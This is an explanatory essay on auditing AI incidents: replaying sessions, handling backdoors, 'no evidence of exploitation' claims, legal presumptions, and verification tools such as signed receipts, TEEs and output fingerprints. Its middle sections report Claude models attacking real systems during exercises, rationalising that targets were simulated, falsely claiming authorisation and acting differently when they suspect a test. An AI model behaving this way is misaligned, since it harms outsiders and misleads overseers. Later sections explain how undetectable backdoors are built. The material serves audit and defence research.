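| Model | System prompt | Replays with an unwanted deletion | Rate |
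| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Old | New | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| New | Old | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| New | New | 48 of 200 | 24% |

An auditor who replayed the session only once on the updated system would have had a 76% chance of seeing no deletion, and might have wrongly cleared the update. The auditor would have needed 11 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

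For two versions with rates p₁ and p₀ and *n* replays each, the 95% range for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n].

The deletion rate is 22 percentage points higher in the fully updated system than in the old one, with a range of 16 to 28, so the update clearly made deletions more likely. With the new model and the old prompt, the rate is 3 points higher than in the old system, but the range for that difference includes zero.

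The two middle rows show why the auditor should change one factor at a time starting from both the old system and the updated one. Making either change alone to the old system seems to have little effect, but undoing either one in the updated system removes most of the deletions. The combination of the two changes causes the deletions, and an auditor who started only from the old system would have missed this.

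The rates also help answer the user's likely question of whether the update caused her loss. The old system deletes files in 2% of replays, so at most 2 of the updated system's 24 percentage points represent deletions that would have happened anyway. The remaining 22 points are 92% of the total, so the probability that the update caused this deletion is at least 92% if the measured rates are accurate and the replays recreate the original conditions well.

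An auditor who replays one session 200 times learns little about the other 854 confirmed deletions, which may have involved other tools or clearer instructions. Replaying 50 randomly chosen sessions 20 times each would be a better way to draw conclusions about them. The auditor should also expect a typical session to go wrong less often in replay than one would guess from the original records, because the search selected sessions that had gone wrong.

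### A compiler bug that was hard to reproduce

In late August 2025, Anthropic changed the code that picks each token when Claude runs on Google's TPU chips. The change exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the token-picking code used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

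Anthropic reports that the bug's behaviour changed with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An auditor who re-ran a failed prompt with extra logging might have seen nothing wrong, because the logging could itself change the result. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

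In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its system occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August it traced this to the compiler mixing two levels of numerical precision, fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking the bug in the approximate method. Replays on the July version would have shown no fault, even though the compiler already contained the bug.

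The engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that reproduced the error on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. Running this code on both changes only the hardware and leaves out the model. When full replays are inconsistent, testing the suspected component alone can be more informative.

The evidence differed between models. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. On Opus 3, user reports were consistent with the bug, and Anthropic reversed the change on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. An audit report might call the bug confirmed on Haiku 3.5, probable on Opus 3 and possible on Sonnet 4. The bug was so erratic that failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected, and the precautionary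 reversal is not evidence that the model had the bug.

### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

Anthropic used replays to investigate why Claude attacked real systems during its cybersecurity exercises. The immediate cause was the misconfiguration that left the models connected to the internet, but that did not explain why they carried on despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic cut the original transcripts off at a chosen action, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from that point many times.

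| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, about to plan the malicious upload | Added signs that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never used the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Engaged with the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
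| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23% of runs, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged |

These results point to different causes. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and its behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was a simulation. If it had acted mainly because it believed this, doubting it should have made it less likely to go ahead. The added signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead, and only a flat statement of fact stopped it.

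Anthropic suspects momentum was part of the explanation. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

This method has limits. Each replay starts with everything the model had already done, so the model may continue a course of action it would not have chosen from the beginning. In the longer continuations, another copy of Claude made up the tool replies, which may have been unrealistic.

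### Replicating the scenario from the beginning

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to see how often such behaviour arises from scratch. The task's only solution lay outside the permitted systems, on an imitation internet. An automated auditor, an AI system that stages a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour, ran this internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something such as fake an identity, plant a malicious package, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system.

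| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 and its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were each run 150 times. With that many runs, chance could hardly explain why Mythos 5 scored so much higher than its successors, though it could easily explain the gap between the two successors. The older models, numbered 4.6 to 4.8, also scored far lower than Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 was an outlier and the table does not show a steady improvement from one generation to the next.

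The rates are specific to this test. The automated auditor was looking for bad behavior, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions occur in ordinary use, so multiplying 82% by the number of real exercises would not give a valid estimate of how many attacks took place.

Comparing different models does not isolate a cause, because their training differs in many ways. Anthropic came closer by experimenting on one model, Mythos 5. It took a copy from midway through training and finished training it with a wider range of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which had developed from the same copy. Anthropic concluded that leaving such exercises out of Mythos 5's training had probably contributed to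 the problem, but it did not find a single root cause.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

Auditors often look for a cause first in the reasoning trace, which can be useful but can also mislead. Mythos 5's trace contains the thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be a genuine attack and "NOT okay", followed by its arguments for deciding that the internet was simulated. A list of tool calls would not have shown that it had considered whether the internet was real.

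Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) took the traces largely at face value. It judged the incidents closer to operational failures on the grounds that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. The revised account in September instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

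The replays also weakened a second July finding. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. Anthropic had seen this as consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it wanted more testing. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may well have been luck.

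Questioning the model afterwards has similar problems. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. An auditor who asks only once, with one wording, may get an answer that depends more on how the question was asked than on the cause.

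With white-box access, investigators can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into sentences. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 mentioned a simulation, the tool's output included signs that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

Despite these problems, Anthropic trusts traces and follow-up answers more than replays or internal measurements, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. This caution is reasonable for replays with edited evidence, since their results can depend on the details of the edit. But when a trace and a well-designed replay disagree about a cause, there is a good case for giving the replay more weight, because it tests whether the supposed cause makes a difference.

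### Models that have changed, disappeared or suspect a test

An auditor can easily replay the wrong model without realising it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, notes that the weights and routing behind a hosted model can change without notice. *Model version attestation*, or checkable proof of which version produced an output, would let the auditor detect such a change. Without it, the auditor can replay a few hundred ordinary requests from the exposure window. If the new outputs differ from the recorded ones much more than repeated runs of the same request differ from each other, something has probably changed. A close match is less conclusive, because an update could fix a rare flaw and leave ordinary replies almost unchanged.

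If the provider has retired the model, outsiders can replay it only if its weights are public or the provider restores it. This makes it important that developers be ready to give investigators access to the version involved, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. When the flaw is in the serving software, auditors may be able to use another model. The Cloudflare leak came from SGLang's handling of overlong prompts, so an auditor could look for it with any model that SGLang serves in the same setup. For a flaw in the weights, a successor model is a poor substitute, as the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows.

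Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In every run of Anthropic's replication with a severely harmful action, the model had treated the simulated situation as fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that it was fake less often than Mythos 5, and did less harm when they did. Part of the difference between the models therefore comes from how convincing each found the simulation. Anthropic also warns that models may behave better when they recognise a test, in which case a clean replay would be falsely reassuring.

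Replaying the original record unaltered is the best protection against the model recognizing a test, because it receives exactly the same text as it did in the incident. Once the replay includes an invented tool reply, the model may be able to detect the difference, so its first action after the recorded text is more trustworthy evidence than anything it does twenty steps later.

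## What no later audit can establish

A replay can fail because nobody kept the model version or the other requests in the batch. Better preparation would remove such obstacles, but others would remain even if every provider and deployer had kept perfect logs. *FALC* (2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems produce at each stage of their life, places most of the difficulty in the stages closest to the model. Established forensic methods largely cover the rest.

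| Question | What better preparation would achieve | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model version produced this output? | An answer, from proof created at the time | Little |
| Did the trigger condition occur? | An answer, if the log has the right fields | Conditions that nobody thought to record |
| Does the model contain a hidden backdoor? | Fewer chances to plant one | Backdoors that no inspection can find |
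| Where did leaked text end up? | Occasional signs that somebody used it | Copies in strangers' hands |
| Whom did a wrong answer harm? | A list of known recipients | People who appear in no record |

Some gaps are deliberate, as when a customer has chosen zero data retention.

### Three investigators of one incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Most of the limits on a later audit in this example could be removed. The possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, instructions hidden in the model's input, a model update, and weak checks on the tool that moves money.

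The firm compares its prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy checks. It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this finding medium confidence. The document could still have contributed in combination with something else, and a check that ran as configured may have been too lax.

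The provider uses *training data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, to trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. This finding gets high confidence. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that such techniques give indications rather than automatic proof, and that in large models they are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The finding is more credible because the provider traced the fault to its own model. If the provider had used the same method to clear itself, outsiders would have had good reason to check the work.

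The regulator has only transcripts and a version name. It studies a *surrogate*, a model that approximates the assistant, and can show that the harmful advice was systematic. The regulator cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in the text the model received, and the provider has since updated the model. Confidence in the regulator's conclusion is low.

These grades mostly concern the cause. For other claims, the order of the investigators changes:

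| Claim | Firm | Provider | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These clients received harmful advice | Strong, from its own logs | Weak without the firm's logs | Strong for the transcripts it holds |
| The retrieved document was enough to cause it | Can test this | Needs the firm's records | Cannot test this |
| Poisoned training data contributed | Can only suspect it | Strong | Cannot separate it from other causes |
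| A particular person poisoned the data | No evidence | Needs records of who supplied the data | No evidence |

In its incident report, the firm therefore grades each claim separately and includes the provider's evidence. With proof of the model version and access to the provider's files, the regulator could check most of these claims itself. But even an investigator with all the weights and training data may be unable to find something a skilled attacker has hidden.

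### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If someone plants one in a widely used model, every deployment of that model contains it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank's access to the model determines whether it can discover the backdoor.

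If the bank has only black-box access, the company can hide a backdoor in any model by adding a check that treats part of each application as a message and part as a digital signature. The check changes the decision only if the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature takes a secret key, so the bank will not find an application that triggers the check, however many it tries. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check, but still could not trigger it.

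Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger, white-box result only for certain simple networks. One type classifies an input *x* by computing

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers term by term and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. A dishonest one picks a secret *k* and draws the gᵢ so that every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and so reverses the decision. To distinguish these gᵢ from honest ones in a reasonable time, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be infeasible. A similar proof for another type of network with one hidden layer rests on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noise.

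Because the company has tampered only with the random numbers, the bank could verify that the right program ran on the right data and still miss the backdoor. The bank could prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers itself, but it would have to do so before the program runs.

Later work extends the white-box result to more realistic models, though always with restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far from practical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. On one standard image dataset, the attack worked more than 93% of the time, and three detectors did little better than guessing. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of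 the original that has random noise added to its weights. An auditor with a trusted hash of the original weights would immediately detect the change.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that when a deep network's first layer is fixed and random, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The paper also reports that people without the key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 can efficiently produce adversarial inputs at least as strong as the owner's, so that backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even if it is undetectable. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes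 building the core of the 2022 backdoor with ordinary Python libraries, so planting one evidently takes no special tools. Statistical tests in that paper found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones.

Attackers who only poison the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns purely from the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, it can teach the auditor's own model too. An auditor with white-box access and as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger condition. After an incident, the logs of hundreds of deployments may contain many triggered requests, which the auditor could use as examples to find the rest. This method does not help an auditor who has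 no examples and wants to know whether a backdoor exists.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for backdoors without such examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner works only if the model has memorised some of the poisoned data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

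An auditor who already has a suspicious request can ask the narrower question of whether that request triggered a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that answering it is feasible for any type of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, if the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, answering it is not feasible in general for functions that a program of reasonable size can compute.

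How much a clean test result is worth depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose the auditor initially puts the probability of a backdoor at *p*, and uses a test that catches a share *s* of backdoors and never flags a clean model. After a clean result, the probability is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor and a scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as it did in its trial, a scan that finds nothing lowers that chance to 1.3%. If the backdoor was designed to be undetectable, the detection rate is practically zero and the chance stays at 10%. An auditor should therefore report which kinds of backdoor the tests could have found, rather than call the model "clean". If an untrusted party trained the model, the training records may be better evidence than the weights. This matters little for accidental flaws, which nobody designed to escape detection.

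### No evidence of exploitation

Companies often announce after an incident that they have found "no evidence of exploitation". This can be true whether they searched thoroughly or kept no logs to search.

Until its disclosure in April 2014, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let anyone read fragments of memory from many of the web's servers, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Netresec's *PCAP or it didn't happen* quotes the Heartbleed website's warning that an attack left nothing abnormal in the logs. Administrators could therefore look for evidence of an attack only in stored copies of their network traffic.

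A few organisations had such copies. The digital rights group EFF looked into two reports that attacks had taken place before the disclosure. It considered one a possible false alarm, because a known scanning program could have produced the same pattern, but found the other "much more troubling". Researchers also searched stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server, and found no attacks from before the disclosure. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet widely in the periods covered. But the longest record covered only about five of the 25 months the flaw existed, and an attacker with a few chosen targets would probably not have touched these networks.

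An auditor can claim that no exploitation took place if exploitation was impossible. In the Amazon Q case, for example, a syntax error kept the planted text from running anywhere. Otherwise the auditor has to show that exploitation would have left a trace, that complete records cover the whole exposure window, and that the search reliably recognises the trace. A random sample is not enough, because it can only put an upper limit on how common exploitation was.

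The same records may answer one question but not another. With complete logs of prompt lengths, Cloudflare could show that a particular customer had sent no oversized prompts and so had not received a stranger's text through the bug those prompts trigger. The logs could not rule out deliberate exploitation, because it can look like normal use.

### Lost copies and missing people

The recipients now have the 155 replies containing other people's text. Their software may have saved the text in chat histories and backups, and an AI agent may have passed it on to another program. Cloudflare could ask the recipients to delete it but would have to take their word that they had, and some may not know what their backups contain.

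Preparation helps a little here. A hospital can add an invented patient with a working email address to its files, so that if a message arrives, it knows somebody has used a copy of the data. If none arrives, the hospital has learned almost nothing, because a thief may have kept the file without using it.

The people affected by a flaw can be as hard to trace as the data. Suppose a city's chatbot wrongly tells some residents that they do not qualify for housing benefit. Those who believe it never apply, so the benefits office has no rejected applications to review. Conversation logs would let an auditor count the wrong answers, but if residents did not have to log in, nobody can tell who received them. Requiring a login still would not identify a neighbour who heard the answer second-hand. It would also create a sensitive archive and might keep some people from asking.

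### Deciding without certainty

An audit can be useful without being certain, because courts and regulators often decide on incomplete evidence. In an ordinary English or American civil case, claimants only have to show that their account is more likely than not. That standard works badly when the only evidence is a rate. In the example of the leak between sessions, 90 of the 250 exposed deployments were affected. A patient who knows only that her hospital was exposed can show a 36% chance that it was affected, so she loses, as does every patient in her position. If the rate had been 60%, they would all have met the standard on this point, including those whose hospitals had leaked nothing.

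Courts can also presume facts against a party that fails to produce evidence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were the finest that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them. By the same reasoning, a court could treat a hospital without logs as affected unless it proves otherwise. Without a rule like this, deployers could protect themselves by keeping no records.

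A hospital may have deleted its logs to protect patients' privacy, long before anyone knew of the flaw. American federal courts let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them to deprive the other side of their use. Routine deletion after 30 days would rarely qualify. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but that wording does not clearly cover logs that nobody ever created. The directive also allows a presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

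A presumption determines who pays without establishing what happened, so the auditor should still list the hospital's status as unknown. Otherwise, the damage estimate will include events that may never have occurred.

Another solution is to offer a remedy to everyone exposed, so that nobody has to identify the victims. After Heartbleed, nobody could tell which servers' keys attackers had copied, so every exposed site needed to replace its keys to be safe. Within a month, only about 10% of the popular sites known to have been vulnerable had replaced their certificates, and 14% of those had reused the old key. A provider that can apply the remedy itself should therefore not leave it to hundreds of deployers.

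*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) applies the same idea to backdoors and compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for a few secretly chosen pairs. Instead of requesting *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each request looks random, so it is unlikely to hit a bad pair. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes errors even less likely. The proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear relationship, so they offer no such protection for a language model.

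Remedies offered to everyone work best when they are cheap and do no harm to people who did not need them. A bank that kept its loan applications can use the corrected system to reassess all those from the exposure window. The city can write to every household, correct the chatbot's mistake and accept late applications with backdated payments, which would also reach residents whom no log could identify. Larger individual losses, such as the photographer's lost commission, still call for individual evidence.

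## Tools that would make later verification possible

Anyone who claims an individual loss has to show which system produced an output, or who saw a piece of data. Auditors can rarely establish either fact unless it was recorded at the time. Digital signatures, special hardware and planted decoys could each supply part of that evidence. Companies already use some of these tools, but others are research prototypes or don't yet exist for AI logs.

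### Signed weights and signed receipts

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model version attestation among the field's open problems because a provider can update a model without notice, and outsiders then cannot reproduce the model's earlier behavior.

Part of the solution is already in use. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes each of a model's weight files and signs the list of hashes with the developer's key. Anyone can later hash their own copy and compare the results with the signed list. The auditor has to trust that the developer kept its key safe. Hashing is quick, since a computer that reads 2 gigabytes per second can hash a one-terabyte model in about eight minutes. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue this way.

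The signature identifies a file but does not show that a server loaded it. For that, the provider would have to send a signed receipt with every reply. In the case of the hospital's discharge letters, it might contain these fields:

| Field in the receipt | What the auditor could check |
| --- | --- |
| Hashes of the input and the reply | Whether the letter on file is the one the provider sent |
| Hash of the weights | Which signed model the provider claims to have run |
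| Hashes of the serving software and settings | Whether the claimed configuration had the flaw |
| Number of input tokens the model read | Whether the model received the whole input |
| Time and sequence number | Whether the request fell in the exposure window, and whether receipts are missing |
| Signature | Whether the provider really issued the receipt |

The settings used to run a model matter as much as its weights. Cloudflare quantises the KV cache of the large models it serves, which changes the numbers a model works with but not the weights file. A receipt with only a hash of the weights would not record this change.

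If a reply is just "approved" or "refused", anyone who sees its hash can work out which it is by hashing both words. To prevent this, the provider should add a random number to the reply before hashing it and give that number only to the hospital.

At about 300 bytes each, receipts for the hospital's 6,000 requests would total less than 2 megabytes. The provider can reduce computation by signing one Merkle root for thousands of receipts at a time. If the provider also sends the root to outside witnesses, an old receipt stays credible even if somebody later steals the signing key.

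A signed receipt contains whatever the provider's software reports, so the auditor still has to trust the provider and its software. But the provider cannot quietly change its account later, and if another method shows that a receipt is false, the signature is evidence against the provider.

Existing services offer only parts of this. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the configuration behind a model changes, but the code is unsigned and does not identify the configuration. NEAR AI and Phala, two smaller providers, let customers fetch a signature over the hashes of a request and its reply.

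### Hardware that vouches for the software

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also sign a certificate, called an *attestation*, of the code running there. That would let an auditor rely on the chip's maker for part of what a receipt claims. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how providers use this for AI models:

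1. The provider publishes its source code and the hash of the finished program.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the code it loads and signs the result.
3. The customer's software compares that hash with the published one and, if they match, encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the machine can read it.
4. Public logs keep the certificates and the changes to the code, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

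If the machine also creates its own signing key and the certificate covers that key, the machine can sign receipts that its operator cannot forge without breaking the hardware. The certificate usually covers the program but not the weights, so the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the receipt.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark co-written by staff at Phala, found that confidential computing slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for large models and long inputs. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the AI chip.

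Private inference services are already on the market. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, processes requests only on servers whose software appears in a public log. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise their use of trusted execution environments (TEEs), and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) have a known physical weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the keys that sign certificates on fully updated Intel machines and could then forge certificates, including for work run on NVIDIA chips with no protection at all. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a provider has to its own machines. A TEE therefore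 protects well against a remote intruder but less well against a dishonest provider, whose forged certificates would still look genuine to an auditor a year later.

Operators can also run the hardware badly. Phala sells only inference in TEEs, yet an attacker took over one of its servers and could read requests during processing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the server was in production without its full hardening. Requests to one DeepSeek model were exposed from 21 October to 8 November 2026. A certificate doesn't protect customers if their software accepts any valid certificate, including one for a less protected configuration.

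A certificate from a trusted execution environment (TEE) identifies the code a machine was running, but doesn't show whether that code is sound. If the published serving software mixes up two customers' data, the TEE will still correctly attest that the machine was running that software. An auditor could still search the public certificates for the flawed version and get a dated list of exposed machines without asking each deployer.

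### Checking a recorded output against a model

An auditor who doubts a receipt, or has none, can test whether the claimed model could have produced the recorded output. This takes much less computing time than generating the output again, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text and score every token in a single pass.

The difficulty is that honest machines also differ slightly, because of rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how large each difference is instead of requiring an exact match. A model's choice of token depends on its scores and on random numbers derived from the seed. If ℓᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* the temperature and gᵢ the random number for that token, a common method picks the token with the highest value of

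ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ.

A verifier with the same model and seed computes these values again. For each recorded token *c*, the *margin* is

maxᵢ(ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ) − (ℓ_c/T + g_c),

which is zero when the verifier would have picked the same token. Suppose the log contains "Queens", with a value of 14.28, and the verifier's own first choice is "New", with 14.30. The margin of 0.02 is the kind of near-tie that rounding can reverse. If "Queens" had a value of only 11.1, the margin would be 3.2, and rounding could not explain it. The verifier averages the margins over the whole reply and compares the result with those from runs known to be correct.

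In the paper's tests, this method could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original after 300 tokens of output. Given one reply from each, it ranked the two correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The provider's only extra task is to record the seed, and the code works with vLLM. The auditor needs the weights and a reference setup that is free of the flaw.

Verdicts on individual replies can be unreliable even when ranking accuracy is high. If the threshold lets through one false alarm per 1,000 replies, checking 2 million replies would produce 2,000 false alarms. Establishing which version was running on 9 March is easier, because the auditor can pool hundreds of replies from that day and see which candidate version fits them best. Without the seed, the auditor can still compare how probable the recorded text is under each version, but will need more text.

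Another approach is for the provider to save a fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it works. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) describe a compact one in *TOPLOC*:

1. For every 32 tokens of output, the provider takes the numbers from the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and stores its coefficients, which take 258 bytes. Storing all the numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kilobytes.
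3. The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and reply to the claimed model and finds its own 128 largest numbers.
4. It evaluates the stored polynomial at those positions and accepts the fingerprint if the values nearly agree.

In the paper's experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Its fingerprints take up 8 bytes per token, about twice as much space as the text. Prime Intellect, which developed the method, has used it to check outside contributors' work when training a model on many people's computers.

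A provider could get around TOPLOC by writing the reply with a cheap model and then running it through the expensive one once, which yields a valid fingerprint. The token margins in *DiFR* would usually expose this, because the expensive model would have produced different words. Karvonen and colleagues also propose their own fingerprint, made by projecting the model's internal numbers onto random directions. It detected 4-bit rounding from two output tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods.

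All these checks compare a reply with a model as a whole. If two versions differ only in how they handle one rare input, only their replies to that input will distinguish them.

### Proofs without the weights

Most providers will not give an auditor their weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* could let the auditor verify a model's replies without them. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then supply, with a reply, a proof that the committed model computes this output from this input. The auditor learns nothing else about the weights and does not have to trust the provider's staff or hardware.

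The proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claim that A · B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For tables A and B of 4,096 rows and columns, checking a claimed product C against a random vector takes about 50 million multiplications, while recomputing the product takes 69 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems combine many such checks with commitments, so that the verifier never sees A or B.

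Generating these proofs takes the provider a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes and quick to verify. At that speed, proofs for all 6,000 of the hospital's requests would take about two months on one machine, and the largest models are many times bigger. The provider also has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the model in the proof differs slightly from the one that served customers.

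These proof systems remain prototypes for models of any size. An auditor could reasonably ask for proofs of a few disputed replies, since the provider can make them afterwards if it has kept the weights and the full input. The provider would have to publish its commitment to the weights before the incident; otherwise it could choose a convenient version of the model later.

### Searching many companies' logs

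An auditor may also need to search hundreds of companies' logs for a trigger condition, and few companies will hand over their customers' prompts. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to write a short program that each deployer runs on its own logs, sending back only the results. The US Food and Drug Administration has long investigated drug side effects this way. In its Sentinel system, insurers and hospitals run the agency's queries behind their own firewalls and return summaries.

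AI logs lack the common format that makes it practical in medicine to run the same query on records held by many organizations. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has been defining shared names for fields such as the model and the number of input tokens, but a deployer can't answer a question about a field it never recorded. The auditor also has to trust each deployer to run the query honestly. Planting a few known cases in each log beforehand and comparing the totals with the provider's bills would both help to check this.

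When the flaw takes judgement to recognise, the auditor can send a reviewing model with the query. Each deployer would run the same open-weight model with the same instructions, and the auditor would measure the model's error rates separately for each deployer.

Some companies may not want to disclose even a count. *Secure aggregation* gives the auditor only the total across companies. Suppose companies A, B and C found 4, 0 and 9 affected events. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. A and B use 17, A and C use 5, and B and C use 8.

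| Company | True count | Calculation | What the auditor receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 + 17 + 5 | 26 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 17 + 8 | −9 |
| C | 9 | 9 − 5 − 8 | −4 |
| Total | 13 | | 13 |

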